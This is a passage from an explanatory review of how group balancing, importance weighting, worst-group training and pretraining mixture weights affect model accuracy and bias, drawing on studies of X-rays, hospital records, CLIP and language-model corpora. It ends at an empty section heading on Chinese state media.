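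In the simplest example, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and half of the digits were red and half green. A model fine-tuned without one colour did almost as well on that colour, but a model fine-tuned on small digits did much worse on large ones. The lists of numbers for small and large digits were about twice as far apart as those for red and green digits.

To measure the separation, Alloula and colleagues used total variation distance. This is 0 when two groups have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap at all. They proved that if the distance between two groups with the same label is at most ε, then for any two allocations

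change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 7 points. The proof assumes that the lists of numbers stay fixed and training changes only the last layer. The theorem implies that groups close together cannot gain much from a different allocation, but it does not imply that groups far apart will gain. Alloula and colleagues support that second claim with their experiments, in which greater separation usually went with a steeper slope.

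Distances are also hard to measure in small samples. In the skin-lesion data, even random groups had a distance above 0.25, so the theorem allowed changes of more than 50 points, which is too loose to be useful. Alloula and colleagues also calculated the distance separately for each number in the list and took the average. That average can never exceed the distance between the complete lists and may be far below it. A small measured distance is therefore a useful warning that balancing may not help, but it does not carry the theorem's guarantee.

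In one experiment, researchers tested whether separation causes the sensitivity by adding a penalty during the first round of training to push the groups' lists closer together. The average slope for five groupings of the X-rays fell from 0.010 to zero, and overall accuracy fell from 79.4 to 73.7 percent. This is weak evidence that separation is the cause, because the original slope was so small.

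Alloula and colleagues also tested three common-sense explanations: that groups benefit most when they were rare in the first round of training, when the model started out bad at them, or when one label is much more common than the other. None of these held on all three real-world datasets, but the second held on two. On the X-rays and the comments, groups with lower initial accuracy gained significantly more from a larger share of the training data, and on the comments the correlation was 0.93.

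Most of these results come from fine-tuning models that had already been trained on data from every group. The X-ray model fine-tuned without any women's X-rays, for example, had earlier been trained on thousands of them. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, how the training data was divided among groups affected a group's test loss up to about ten times as much as when they fine-tuned only the last layer. Developers who adapt an existing model can sometimes skip balancing their own data by sex or race because the model's original training data already included those groups.

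### Records from other hospitals

In the experiments so far, a group's records all came from one dataset, but developers who need more records often have to get them elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients to the training data, either from another hospital or from the same one, and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group.

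The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from the best, median and worst source of extra patients.

| Source of extra patients | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

At one hospital, adding patients from any source improved accuracy for Black and White patients, but adding them from nearly every source reduced it for the "Other" group. Choosing sources that raised a group's share of the training set, or that had more patients from the group, did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. Tan and colleagues also tried choosing hospitals whose patients most resembled the target hospital's, but that did not reliably work either.

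Accuracy did track the difference between how often a model predicted an outcome for a group and how often it happened. If a model predicts that 5 percent of a group will die and 15 percent do, it must be wrong about at least 10 percent of the group. Adding patients who die at a very different rate can increase this difference, whatever their race. In the minority groups, accuracy tended to rise when a new data source reduced the difference. This finding is of limited use for planning, because a developer has to train and test a model with each source to find out which one reduces the difference. Accuracy and the difference are also partly linked by arithmetic, since both count the same mistakes.

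The study found no reliable link between a group's share of the data and accuracy for that group, but this is limited evidence because many of the groups were tiny. One hospital had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven, and a single extra mistake would change their accuracy by 14 points. In a second dataset, from a Boston hospital, adding emergency patients to the data on urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent data included only 17 Black patients. Even if a dozen sources were equally good, chance would also produce a gap between the best and worst results. The study shows that developers cannot rely on a group's share when choosing data, but share may still have an effect.

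Rolf and colleagues found a clearer case of extra data doing harm. One of the medical studies in their collection of skin-lesion images supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All of its lesions were benign, and many of its pictures contained coloured dots that made them easy to recognise. Leaving this study out improved the model on images from the other studies. The chance that it scored a malignant lesion as more suspicious than a benign one rose from 89.0 to 90.5 percent. Their formula cannot produce this result, because it assumes that error never rises as the training set grows.

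### Unbalanced mixes that match the balanced one

Even if a group's share is an unreliable guide, equal shares might be the safest choice. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether equal shares are the only mix that works well. They defined each group by a label and another attribute. In one dataset, the label is waterbird or landbird and the other attribute is a water or land background, which makes four groups. If most waterbirds in the training data are shown against water, the model can learn to judge by the background and then misclassify a waterbird shown against land.

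The researchers used four datasets, three of images and one of online comments. For each dataset, they trained models on 343 mixes of the four groups and tested them on data with equal numbers from every group. Many unbalanced mixes did about as well as the balanced one, and some did better. The best of 343 results will be partly due to luck, so the evidence that an unbalanced mix can match the balanced one is stronger than the evidence that it can do better.

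A simplified mathematical model explains the ties. In it, the balanced mix is 92.1 percent accurate, and a tenth of all mixes reach at least 91.8 percent. Suppose 30 percent of the pictures are waterbirds on water, 30 percent are waterbirds on land, 20 percent are landbirds on water, and 20 percent are landbirds on land. The numbers are unequal, but the background does not help predict the bird, so training does not favor using it. The formulas of Pan and colleagues give this mix an accuracy of 91.9 percent. Many mixes besides the balanced one keep the background from predicting the label.

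Pan and colleagues also used their formulas to choose which records to add next. Starting from three badly unbalanced mixes, this method raised accuracy faster than moving straight towards balance. They picked those three mixes because the theory predicted a large difference, so the advantage will usually be smaller. The method requires an estimate of how easily a model can distinguish each attribute, and the main results cover only two attributes with two values each.

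### When targeted collection works

These results are easier to reconcile given what each experiment changed. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, most of Rolf and colleagues' experiments, and Pan and colleagues' comparison of 343 mixes, the training set stayed the same size, so every record added from one group replaced a record from another. The companies that improved their face-classification products could add new faces while keeping the old ones. Raising a group's share of the data can fail to help that group because the replaced records were nearly as useful for it. In that case, adding records from almost any group without removing others would have helped.

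Additional records also help a group most when it has very few. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, the slopes were about twice as steep near the extremes, where one group had less than 10 percent of the data, as across the whole range. Darker-skinned women were probably close to that extreme in the training data for early face-classification products, whereas women made up about half of the X-ray data. This is consistent with new data having helped the face classifiers so much and the X-ray models so little.

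New records must also resemble the cases developers will use the model on. A hospital that wants better predictions for its own Black patients may gain little from records of Black patients elsewhere whose illnesses and death rate differ. Rolf and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Abernethy and colleagues that repeatedly collected data from whichever group the model predicted least accurately. This raised the lowest accuracy among the groups. The method checks accuracy after each round, so developers can see when a group has stopped improving.

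A developer can make a similar check before paying for new data by training the model on a quarter, a half and all of a group's existing records. If the group's error is still falling when all the records are used, more records from the same source will probably help. If it has levelled off, the remaining error is more likely to come from the form of the model, missing features or faulty labels. For a very small group, the results may be too noisy to tell, and the developer may have to collect some new data to find out. Rolf and colleagues warn that such collection can burden the group's members with surveillance or bypass their consent, which is a reason to start with a small batch.

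## Weighting examples while a model is trained

Survey researchers apply weights when they calculate an estimate. Developers can apply the same weights earlier, while a model is still learning, by multiplying each example's loss by a weight:

weighted objective = (1/n) × the sum over all examples of weight × loss(prediction, label)

An example's weight is the share of cases like it in the target population divided by their share in the training data. Machine-learning researchers call this method importance weighting. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, cite a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson as one of the method's origins. That paper set out inverse-probability weighting for surveys.

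### The survey estimator applied to a model's errors

Suppose graduates are half of the population but 80 percent of the training data, as in the passport survey. A model is wrong about 10 percent of graduates and 30 percent of non-graduates. Its error rate in the training data is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 percent. With the passport survey's weights of 0.625 for graduates and 2.5 for non-graduates, this becomes 0.8 × 0.625 × 10 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30 = 20 percent, which is the model's error rate in the population.

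The general proof, which Kimura and Hino (2024) set out in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, works because the training shares cancel. Each kind of case counts in proportion to

training share × (target share ÷ training share) = target share

Like survey weights, training weights work only if every kind of case has some chance of entering the data and if, among cases with the same recorded features, entry does not depend on the label.

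Importance weights can also make training unstable. One remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. For example, a power of 0.5 turns weights of 0.625 and 2.5 into 0.79 and 1.58. This makes training steadier but leaves some bias, much as capping weights does in a survey.

The discussion so far concerns the error of one fixed model. Training chooses among many possible models, and weighting the examples helps only if it changes that choice.

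### Why weights may not change a flexible model

Suppose a model is trained to predict how long patients will stay in hospital by minimising squared error. Younger patients stay 4 days on average and older patients 10, and the training set contains 80 younger patients and 20 older ones. If the model must predict the same number for everyone, it will predict 5.2 days, or 7 if weights make the two age groups count equally. But a model that can use age will predict 4 days for younger patients and 10 for older ones with or without the weights, because it can reduce one group's error without increasing the other's.

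Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the effect of weighting depends on whether the model's formula can express the true relationship between features and labels. If it can, the true parameters give the lowest expected loss for every kind of case, and therefore the lowest average loss however the cases are weighted. Tian (2024) gives a short version of the proof in *Lecture 3*. If the formula is too simple, the model has to make mistakes on some kinds of case, and the weights influence which kinds.

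Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example, even the mislabelled ones. Once a network fits them all, weighting the examples can't shift training errors from one group to another, because none are left. The network may still be wrong about new cases, and more often for one group than for another, but the weights apply only to the training examples.

### Class weights that lost their effect

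Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They varied the weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained each network for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect.

On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a given test image. Networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78 percent of the time. The 82 percent is somewhat inflated because each weighted model's answer was a majority vote of nine runs, but agreement this high still makes a large effect of the weights unlikely.

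The effect of the weights also faded when the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, this took more than 100 epochs. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so many stop while their weights still have an effect.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between a network's layers. After 1,000 epochs, the weights still affected networks with batch normalisation, but not the same networks without it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made no difference. A weight of 10 always makes one survey record count as ten, but in a neural network its effect depends on how long training lasts and how strong the L2 penalty is. Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose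 either.

When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat images or some of the dog images from the training data, the networks assigned more test images to the class that was now larger, as well as more photographs of other things and more images of random noise. Giving the larger class less weight by the same factor did not restore the balance. The researchers suggest that a network's final answers depend on where the training examples lie, which removing examples can change, and not on how much each example counts.

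Developers with plenty of data may therefore do better to discard examples from the larger group, although cutting 5,000 records to match a group of 500 loses 4,500. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that, on a small artificial dataset, discarding examples raised accuracy for the worst-off group, while weighting did so only if training stopped at the right time. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that accuracy for the worst-off group collapsed during long fine-tuning on celebrity photographs and online comments, whether examples of the rarer class had larger weights or appeared more often. This probably happened because the models memorised the few examples they had from the smallest group.

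### Why the effect fades, and why stopping early helps

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. The usual losses for classification keep falling as a model becomes more confident, even after it gets every training example right, so training keeps making the parameters larger. Suppose example A lies 1 unit from the boundary between two classes and example B lies 2 units from it. If s is the size of the parameters, their losses are roughly e^(−s) and e^(−2s). Now give B a weight of 256:

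B's weighted loss ÷ A's loss = 256 × e^(−2s) ÷ e^(−s) = 256 × e^(−s)

When s is 5, the ratio is 1.7, so B has more influence than A, but the ratio falls to 0.01 when s is 10. The weight stays fixed while the exponential shrinks, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually determine its position. Training moves the boundary towards the position that leaves the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights.

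This can take a very long time. For straight boundaries, Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining difference is at most proportional to 1 ÷ log(number of steps). Halving that limit requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. For neural networks, they prove only that the width of the gap does not depend on the weights. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights permanently affect where a straight boundary ends up.

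The theory also fits Byrd and Lipton's results on regularisation. Strong L2 penalties and early stopping keep the parameters from growing without limit, so the example weights still affect the trained model. Dropout does not limit the parameters in this way. Weighting can also work when only a network's last layer is retrained, because that layer may have too few parameters to fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose weights in that setting.

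Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, looked at what weights do before their effect fades. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 images of two kinds and 10 of the others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but it did not distinguish the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together, and much of the improvement came by step 70.

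In their simplified mathematical model, if common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first, or ten times as long when R = 100. Weighting examples in proportion to 1 ÷ √(class frequency) reduces that ratio from 10 to about 1.3, and the weighted ratio never exceeds 1.42, however large R is. Training ends with the same predictions on the training data with or without the weights. The model leaves out the content of the images and does not cover accuracy on new ones, so it shows why stopping training early can help but not when to stop.

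### Language models that see most text once

During pretraining, a language model usually processes most of its text only once or a few times, not hundreds of times. It also cannot predict every next word correctly, since the same opening words can continue in many ways. The weights should therefore keep their effect, but this is an inference, as Byrd and Lipton studied small classification tasks and not pretraining.

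There is some indirect evidence that giving some examples extra emphasis can still help after one or two passes through the data. *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026) describes a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on four languages. Showing the model the Urdu and Swahili text twice instead of once reduced the average loss on those languages by 3.6 percent. The repetition also increased the computing used for training by 3.6 percent, so the weights were not the only thing that changed.

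Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Upsample or Upweight?* that repeating text is equivalent to weighting it more heavily if every training step uses the whole dataset. In practice, each step uses a small random batch, so the two methods differ. Suppose one example in 1,000 is in Swahili and developers want Swahili to supply a tenth of the training objective. With weights, most batches of 100 contain no Swahili, and a few contain one Swahili example that counts about 100 times as much as any other. If developers sample Swahili more often instead, each batch contains about ten Swahili examples.

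In the translation experiments of Li and colleagues, training progressed faster with sampling than with weighting, though both methods reached the same loss. Heavy sampling also caused overfitting on Romanian, which had 600,000 training examples, while French had 40 million. They therefore sampled rare languages heavily at first, and later in proportion to their share of the data. In a separate test on a four-language model, this schedule gave lower losses than the alternatives on Italian, Chinese and Swahili, and matched them on English.

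### Weighting by current error

Importance weights require a target population, which developers often cannot specify. Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, avoids the question by minimising the loss of whichever group has the highest:

worst-group objective = the largest of the groups' average losses

This amounts to weighting groups by their current error. The group with the highest loss gets all the weight until its loss falls below another group's, and then the weight moves to that other group. Because the weights depend on these losses rather than on each group's share of the population, the result no longer estimates average error for the public.

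*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares this method with ordinary training on three tasks. The first is the waterbird task, where only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The second is recognising blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the men are blond. The third is judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where models tend to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction. The table gives test accuracy for the worst-off group, in percent.

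| Task | Ordinary, full training | Worst-group, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Worst-group, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Blond hair | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Sentences | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With full training, worst-group training helped on the birds but hardly at all on the other tasks. As with fixed weights, this is because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss even on the worst-off group, which leaves little to improve. Stopping early prevented this, but it lowered the average accuracy of worst-group training by 4.2 points on the birds, 2.9 on blond hair and 0.6 on the sentences. Early stopping also made ordinary training worse on two tasks, so the fairest comparison is with the better of the two ordinary results on each task, full or early-stopped. Compared with those, worst-group training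 with early stopping raised accuracy on the worst-off group by 26, 47 and 12 points.

The method requires a group label for every training example, and it can go wrong if one group's labels are much noisier than the others'. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the model may then overfit to the noise. Training would keep putting weight on a group whose errors no model could remove, leaving less for groups whose errors could still be reduced.

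### Making group and label independent

Developers can also choose weights that make group and label statistically independent:

weight = (group's share × label's share) ÷ share with both

Suppose a dataset contains 100 women, of whom 50 are blond, and 100 men, of whom 7 are blond. Blond people are 28.5 percent of the data and men are 50 percent, so if hair color were independent of sex, blond men would be 14.25 percent. They are actually 3.5 percent, so each gets a weight of 14.25 divided by 3.5, or about 4.1. After weighting, 28.5 percent of each sex is blond.

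Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, found that whether this works depends on what causes what. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was small or large. Each image also had a tag, 0 or 1, which helped set the colour of a band of noise across the top. In the original data, the tag was strongly related to the digit's size. The diagram shows two of the causal structures they tested, with "~~~" marking the unwanted link that balancing removes.

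```
Tag alone sets the colour:
    shape <-- SIZE ~~~ TAG --> colour

Size and tag together set the colour:
    shape <-- SIZE ~~~ TAG --> colour
              SIZE ----------> colour
```

When the tag alone set the colour, balancing raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 38 to 84 percent on test images with no link between tag and size. When size and tag both set the colour, a network trained on balanced data got every image in the worst-off group wrong.

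| Size | Tag | Colour if the tag alone sets it | Colour if both set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | Red | Red |
| Small | 1 | Blue | Blue |
| Large | 0 | Red | Blue |
| Large | 1 | Blue | Blue |

Suppose balancing makes all four rows equally common. If the tag alone sets the colour, half of the red images show small digits and half show large ones, so colour doesn't predict size. If the tag and the digit's size together set the colour, every red image shows a small digit, and a network can learn that red means small. A network that learns this will fail on large digits with red noise, which appear in the test but never in training. The overall accuracy of 67 percent fits this explanation, since three groups at about 90 percent and one at zero would average about that.

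In another experiment, a green cross in the corner of the image was also linked to the digit's size. The researchers balanced only the tag, and accuracy for the worst-off group was 56 percent. Balancing also did less well when the features determined the label instead of the reverse. The researchers tested this with product reviews, where the text determines whether readers find a review helpful, and added artificial word endings as the tag. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 9 to 40 percent, which is still worse than guessing.

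Researchers rarely have a causal diagram for real photographs. On a small sample of CelebA, balancing sex and hair colour raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 31 to 67 percent, still below the overall accuracy of 84 percent. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that some other trait linked to hair colour explains the remaining gap, but could not identify it. They balanced their data mostly by discarding examples. Weighting the examples instead might work less well in large networks, where the effect of weights can fade.

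### Models trained on weighted health surveys

Health surveys are a good test of importance weighting because they come with carefully constructed weights. For example, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) deliberately includes extra older people and gives each of them less weight. In *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 methodological papers on using such data to train models and ran their own tests on the 2021–2023 survey. Applying the weights lowered the estimated share of adults with diabetes from 14.9 to 12.1 percent.

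The weights also changed how good a model appeared to be. Oh and colleagues measured how often a simple model gave a person with diabetes a higher risk score than a person without it. The same model did so 74.3 percent of the time in the unweighted sample and 77.5 percent of the time with weights.

Using the weights in training had a less certain effect. In one test of a more flexible method, weighted training raised the weighted score from 80.9 to 83.0 percent, but the confidence intervals overlapped. In another, which divided the data differently, it did slightly worse than unweighted training. A likely reason is that the model already used age, which accounts for much of the difference between the sample and the population, so weighting by age had little left to correct. If developers can make only one change, Oh and colleagues advise weighting the evaluation.

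An older NHANES sample gave similar results. MacNell, Feinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing machine learning methods with complex survey data*, predicted deaths among 15,820 people and scored the models by F1, which combines the share of deaths a model predicts with the share of its predicted deaths that occur. A model trained and tested without weights scored 81.9 percent, and one trained and tested with them scored 77.4. The unweighted model scored 77.0 when tested with weights, so its apparent advantage came entirely from testing it on an unrepresentative mix of people. Kim, Rogers and Wang (2026), in *Machine learning models for chronic disease risks using complex survey data*, found that the survey design moderately affected accuracy for hypertension and diabetes. It also affected which variables the models selected as important, which matters to researchers looking for risk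 factors.

A survey's design includes clusters as well as weights. NHANES samples people in geographic clusters, and people in the same cluster tend to be alike. If a developer splits the records at random, people from the same cluster can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model can score well by learning patterns specific to that cluster. Ignoring the design also makes results look too precise. In tests by Oh and colleagues, the standard error of average age was 0.22 years when they treated the data as a simple random sample and 0.54 years when they accounted for the weights and clusters.

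## Evidence from reweighted web-scale corpora

Developers of large models also reweight their training data, on a far larger scale than in the health-survey studies and for a different purpose.

### How developers choose mixture weights

Developers first divide a corpus into domains, such as web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. Each domain's mixture weight is its share of the training text. Because the total amount of training text is fixed, a larger share for code means a smaller share for something else.

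DoReMi (2023), an early automated method, adapted worst-group training. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that DoReMi compares a small model with a reference model that performs well, and gives more weight to domains where the small model lags further behind. It then averages these weights over the small model's training and uses the averages to train the full-size model. The comparison should make a domain less likely to get a large weight just because its text is hard for any model to predict.

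Many newer methods train a large number of small trial models instead. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the version they developed for Olmo 3, a family of open language models:

1. Train small models on different mixes and test each one.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the test results from the mix.
3. Choose the mix with the best predicted result.

The trial models had 30 million parameters each, and the ranking of mixes was nearly the same as with billion-parameter models. About three trial models per domain were enough, or 75 for a corpus divided into 24 topics. An earlier method, RegMix, used 512 trial models for 17 domains. *RegMix-D* (2026) reports better results with 128. The method does this by using each trial model's loss throughout training and letting the mix change while the full-size model trains.

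All these methods are designed to improve capability. In the *Olmix* experiments, the objective was to minimise the average error in predicting correct answers on 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and common-sense knowledge. The best mix did 12 percent better than a mix proportional to the domains' sizes, and it matched that mix's final performance in a third of the training steps.

A domain's best weight depends on the tests, the other domains and the size of the model, so such weights do not estimate any population. The share of graduates in a country, by contrast, is the same whatever a pollster plans to ask. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed the RegMix trials and found that several domains that looked weak by themselves became useful when combined with web text. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) cites evidence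 that the best mix for a small model may work poorly for a large one. *Olmix* pulls the mix towards the domains' natural shares, but these are only the proportions of text that the developers had collected.

Mixture weights also leave the proportions inside each domain unchanged. If all web pages form one domain, doubling its weight doubles every web author's contribution, so a group that wrote 1 percent of the web text still supplies 1 percent of it. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, point out that better methods of choosing weights cannot recover distinctions lost when the data were divided into domains.

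### Small languages and the cost of repetition

Many developers give small languages extra weight. A common method is temperature sampling, which sets each language's share by the rule

language's share ∝ (amount of text in the language)^(1/τ)

When τ is 1, each language keeps its natural share, and larger values bring the shares closer together. If one language has a thousand times as much text as another, the first language gets about 300 times the other's share with τ at 1.21, but only eight times its share with τ at 3.33.

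*Equity with Efficiency* (2026) used a τ of 1.21 for a corpus in eleven languages, which lowered the share of English from 94.3 to 89.7 percent. The researchers chose this value to match the share of English in the training data of Meta's language model Llama 2. They did not base it on the number of people who speak each language.

How much extra weight developers give small languages depends on whom they want to serve. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) tested temperature sampling on a language model. Raising τ from 1.43 to 3.33, which gives small languages more weight, improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.55 to 3.22 on a language with little text, but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 on one with plenty. The developers cared more about the large languages and decided against the extra weight. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a speech-recognition system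 for more than 1,600 languages, aimed to support small languages as well as possible. In its tests, equal shares gave the best results for those languages and natural shares gave by far the worst. Neither reflects how many people speak a language.

Extra weight for a small language soon means repeating the same text:

passes = language's share of training × total training text ÷ unique text in the language

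If a training run of 10 billion tokens is 10 percent German but only 50 million tokens of German are available, the model goes through them 20 times. A widely used rule limits repetition to about four passes, but it comes from experiments in which all the training text repeated. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied the more common case, where scarce text repeats alongside fresh text in another language or on other subjects. In more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, the best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. With too many passes, the model's error on new text in the scarce language began to rise.

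Even harmless repetition has diminishing returns. Sedova and colleagues model repeated text as equivalent to a smaller amount of fresh text:

equivalent fresh text = unique text × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1) ÷ r₁))]

Here r₁ is a number fitted to the results. If r₁ were 10, then 15 passes would be worth about 8.5 times the unique text, and no amount of repetition could be worth more than 11 times the unique text.

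Many developers set a limit in advance on how many times the model passes over the same text. The *Olmix* team tested a cap of four passes, and *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) used six. With the six-pass cap, Swedish and Persian had enough text for a single pass, Estonian needed 4.5, and most of the other languages hit the cap. A cap can change the whole mix. As Chen and colleagues relaxed their cap, software development text gained weight because it helped on the tests, and literature lost weight.

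Repeating a page 20 times trains a model more on the same words but adds no new writer. Fresh text was also better for capability than repeated text. In a separate experiment on text quality, Sedova and colleagues compared training sets drawn from the top 1 percent and the top 10 percent of web documents by quality score. After 30 billion tokens of training, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the top 1 percent and 2.33 with the top 10 percent. A looser filter may also let in writers whom a strict one excludes, though Sedova and colleagues did not record who the writers were.

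A model can get better at a language while that language's share of the training data falls. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) compared two remedies for a shortage of Arabic text, and adding English text worked better than adjusting the training settings.

### Balancing a billion images and captions

Mixture weights are seldom based on people's traits. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of balancing data by perceived gender. They trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, each on a billion image–text pairs. Some versions used the original data and others the balanced data, so the study was an experiment and not just a correlation.

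The researchers distinguished two faults in the data. Suppose a dataset shows 800 men and 200 women, and 10 percent of the men but only 2 percent of the women are pilots. Men are overrepresented, and they are also more likely than women to be shown as pilots. Discarding 600 men at random would equalize the counts but leave about 20 male pilots and 4 female ones. If most of the male pilots were discarded instead, the association would disappear, but men would still far outnumber women.

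Their balancing method corrects both faults by giving each pair a probability of staying in the dataset, chosen to even out the counts and make gender statistically independent of occupation. This removed about 10 percent of the pairs.

Each fault in the data has a counterpart in the trained model. Skewed counts can skew the model's outputs, which the researchers measured by checking whether CLIP favoured "man" or "woman" as a label for 8,000 general photographs. They measured association bias by comparing how the model matched occupations to pictures of men and to pictures of women.

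Balancing reduced both faults, while more training on the original data did not reduce output skew and increased association bias. When the researchers switched between original and balanced data partway through some runs, the data used last largely determined output skew, even when it made up only 10 percent of training. A short final round on balanced data therefore effectively reduces output skew, but a similar round on skewed data can bring it back. Association bias changed slowly, in line with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that came first or last.

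The researchers also tried balancing proxy variables, such as "computer" and "briefcase". CLIP might link pilots to men even if the two are independent in the data, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere. Making gender independent of these proxies as well reduced output skew further, especially in models with larger internal representations and more training. But it also made the method less effective at correcting association bias, probably because the method could not satisfy all the constraints at once, so the extra ones interfered with the original aim of separating gender from occupation.

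Balancing did not significantly change the models' accuracy in labelling people as men or women, so it did not work by making them unable to recognise gender. The models became better at classifying images but worse at matching images to captions. Balancing had removed many pictures of people, who appear in more than 40 percent of the images in one standard matching test but in few of those in most classification tests.

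This drawback disappeared in a follow-up with SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, trained on 10 billion examples after a filter had removed pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. Balancing slightly improved both main abilities. To measure association bias, the researchers showed the model one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

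| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 29.9 points means that the model chose one sex about 65 percent of the time and the other 35 percent. Balancing reduced the largest association by 12 to 28 percent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient for obtaining fair behavior downstream". They recommend using balanced data from the start of training and combining it with changes to the training method and to the finished model.

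One reason for the remaining bias may be that the researchers had to infer gender and occupation from the images and captions, so they could balance only what their labels captured. They also aimed to make occupation independent of gender, which was a choice about how a model should behave. Most nurses in many countries are women, so a sample that accurately represented the workforce would contain the association the researchers wanted to remove.

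### The political content of training text

Some of the evidence on language models is only correlational. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political leaning of six open datasets used to train three families of language models. They randomly sampled English documents, excluding code and mathematics from the pretraining data, and used two other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

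The researchers measured the trained models' opinions using 239 statements from European websites that help voters compare parties. They asked about each statement 2,160 times in varied wordings and combined the answers into positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The last column of the table gives the correlation between these positions and those in the training documents, where 1 is a perfect match.

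| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 | 0.66 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
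| Preferred answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 | 0.93 |

The models' positions closely matched those in their training data, and the match was already strong before post-training. Every result was statistically significant except the one for the Pile, probably because Pythia gave many invalid answers. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher than measured, since the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

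Ceron and colleagues did not change any data, and they describe the link as an association. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only eight policy issues and the positions in the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's opinions would therefore probably correlate almost as well with a dataset it was never trained on. The results are consistent with models picking up opinions from their training text, but they cannot show how much a model's opinions would change if its developers halved the ratio.

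A ratio of two to one also does not show that a corpus misrepresents any particular population. Ceron and colleagues argue that developers should disclose what their data contain. They do not recommend equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

### State media in Chinese training data

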